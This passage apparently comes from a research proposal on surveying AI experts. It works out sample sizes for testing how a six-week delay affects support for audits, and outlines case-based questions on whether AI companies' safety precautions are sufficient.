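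To measure how much a delay would reduce support for audits, researchers could randomly give half the respondents the general statement on audits and the other half a version that specifies a six-week delay. If support fell from 98% to 80%, about 45 answers to each version would usually be enough to detect the change. Detecting a fall to 90% would take about 135 answers to each. The 2023 invitation list had 92 names, so such a survey would have to recruit beyond AGI specialists, which would also make the opinions more independent.

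To judge whether a company's safety practices are sufficient, experts would need to read a description of all of them, estimate the risk that remains, and name the failure they consider most likely. To judge whether a company was at fault for not taking a precaution, they would need short case descriptions that vary the company's size, the model's abilities, the cost of the precaution and what rivals were doing. They would say in each case whether a careful company would have taken the precaution. Researchers could also put some of these cases to people who have had to decide whether to release a model, and ask what they did.
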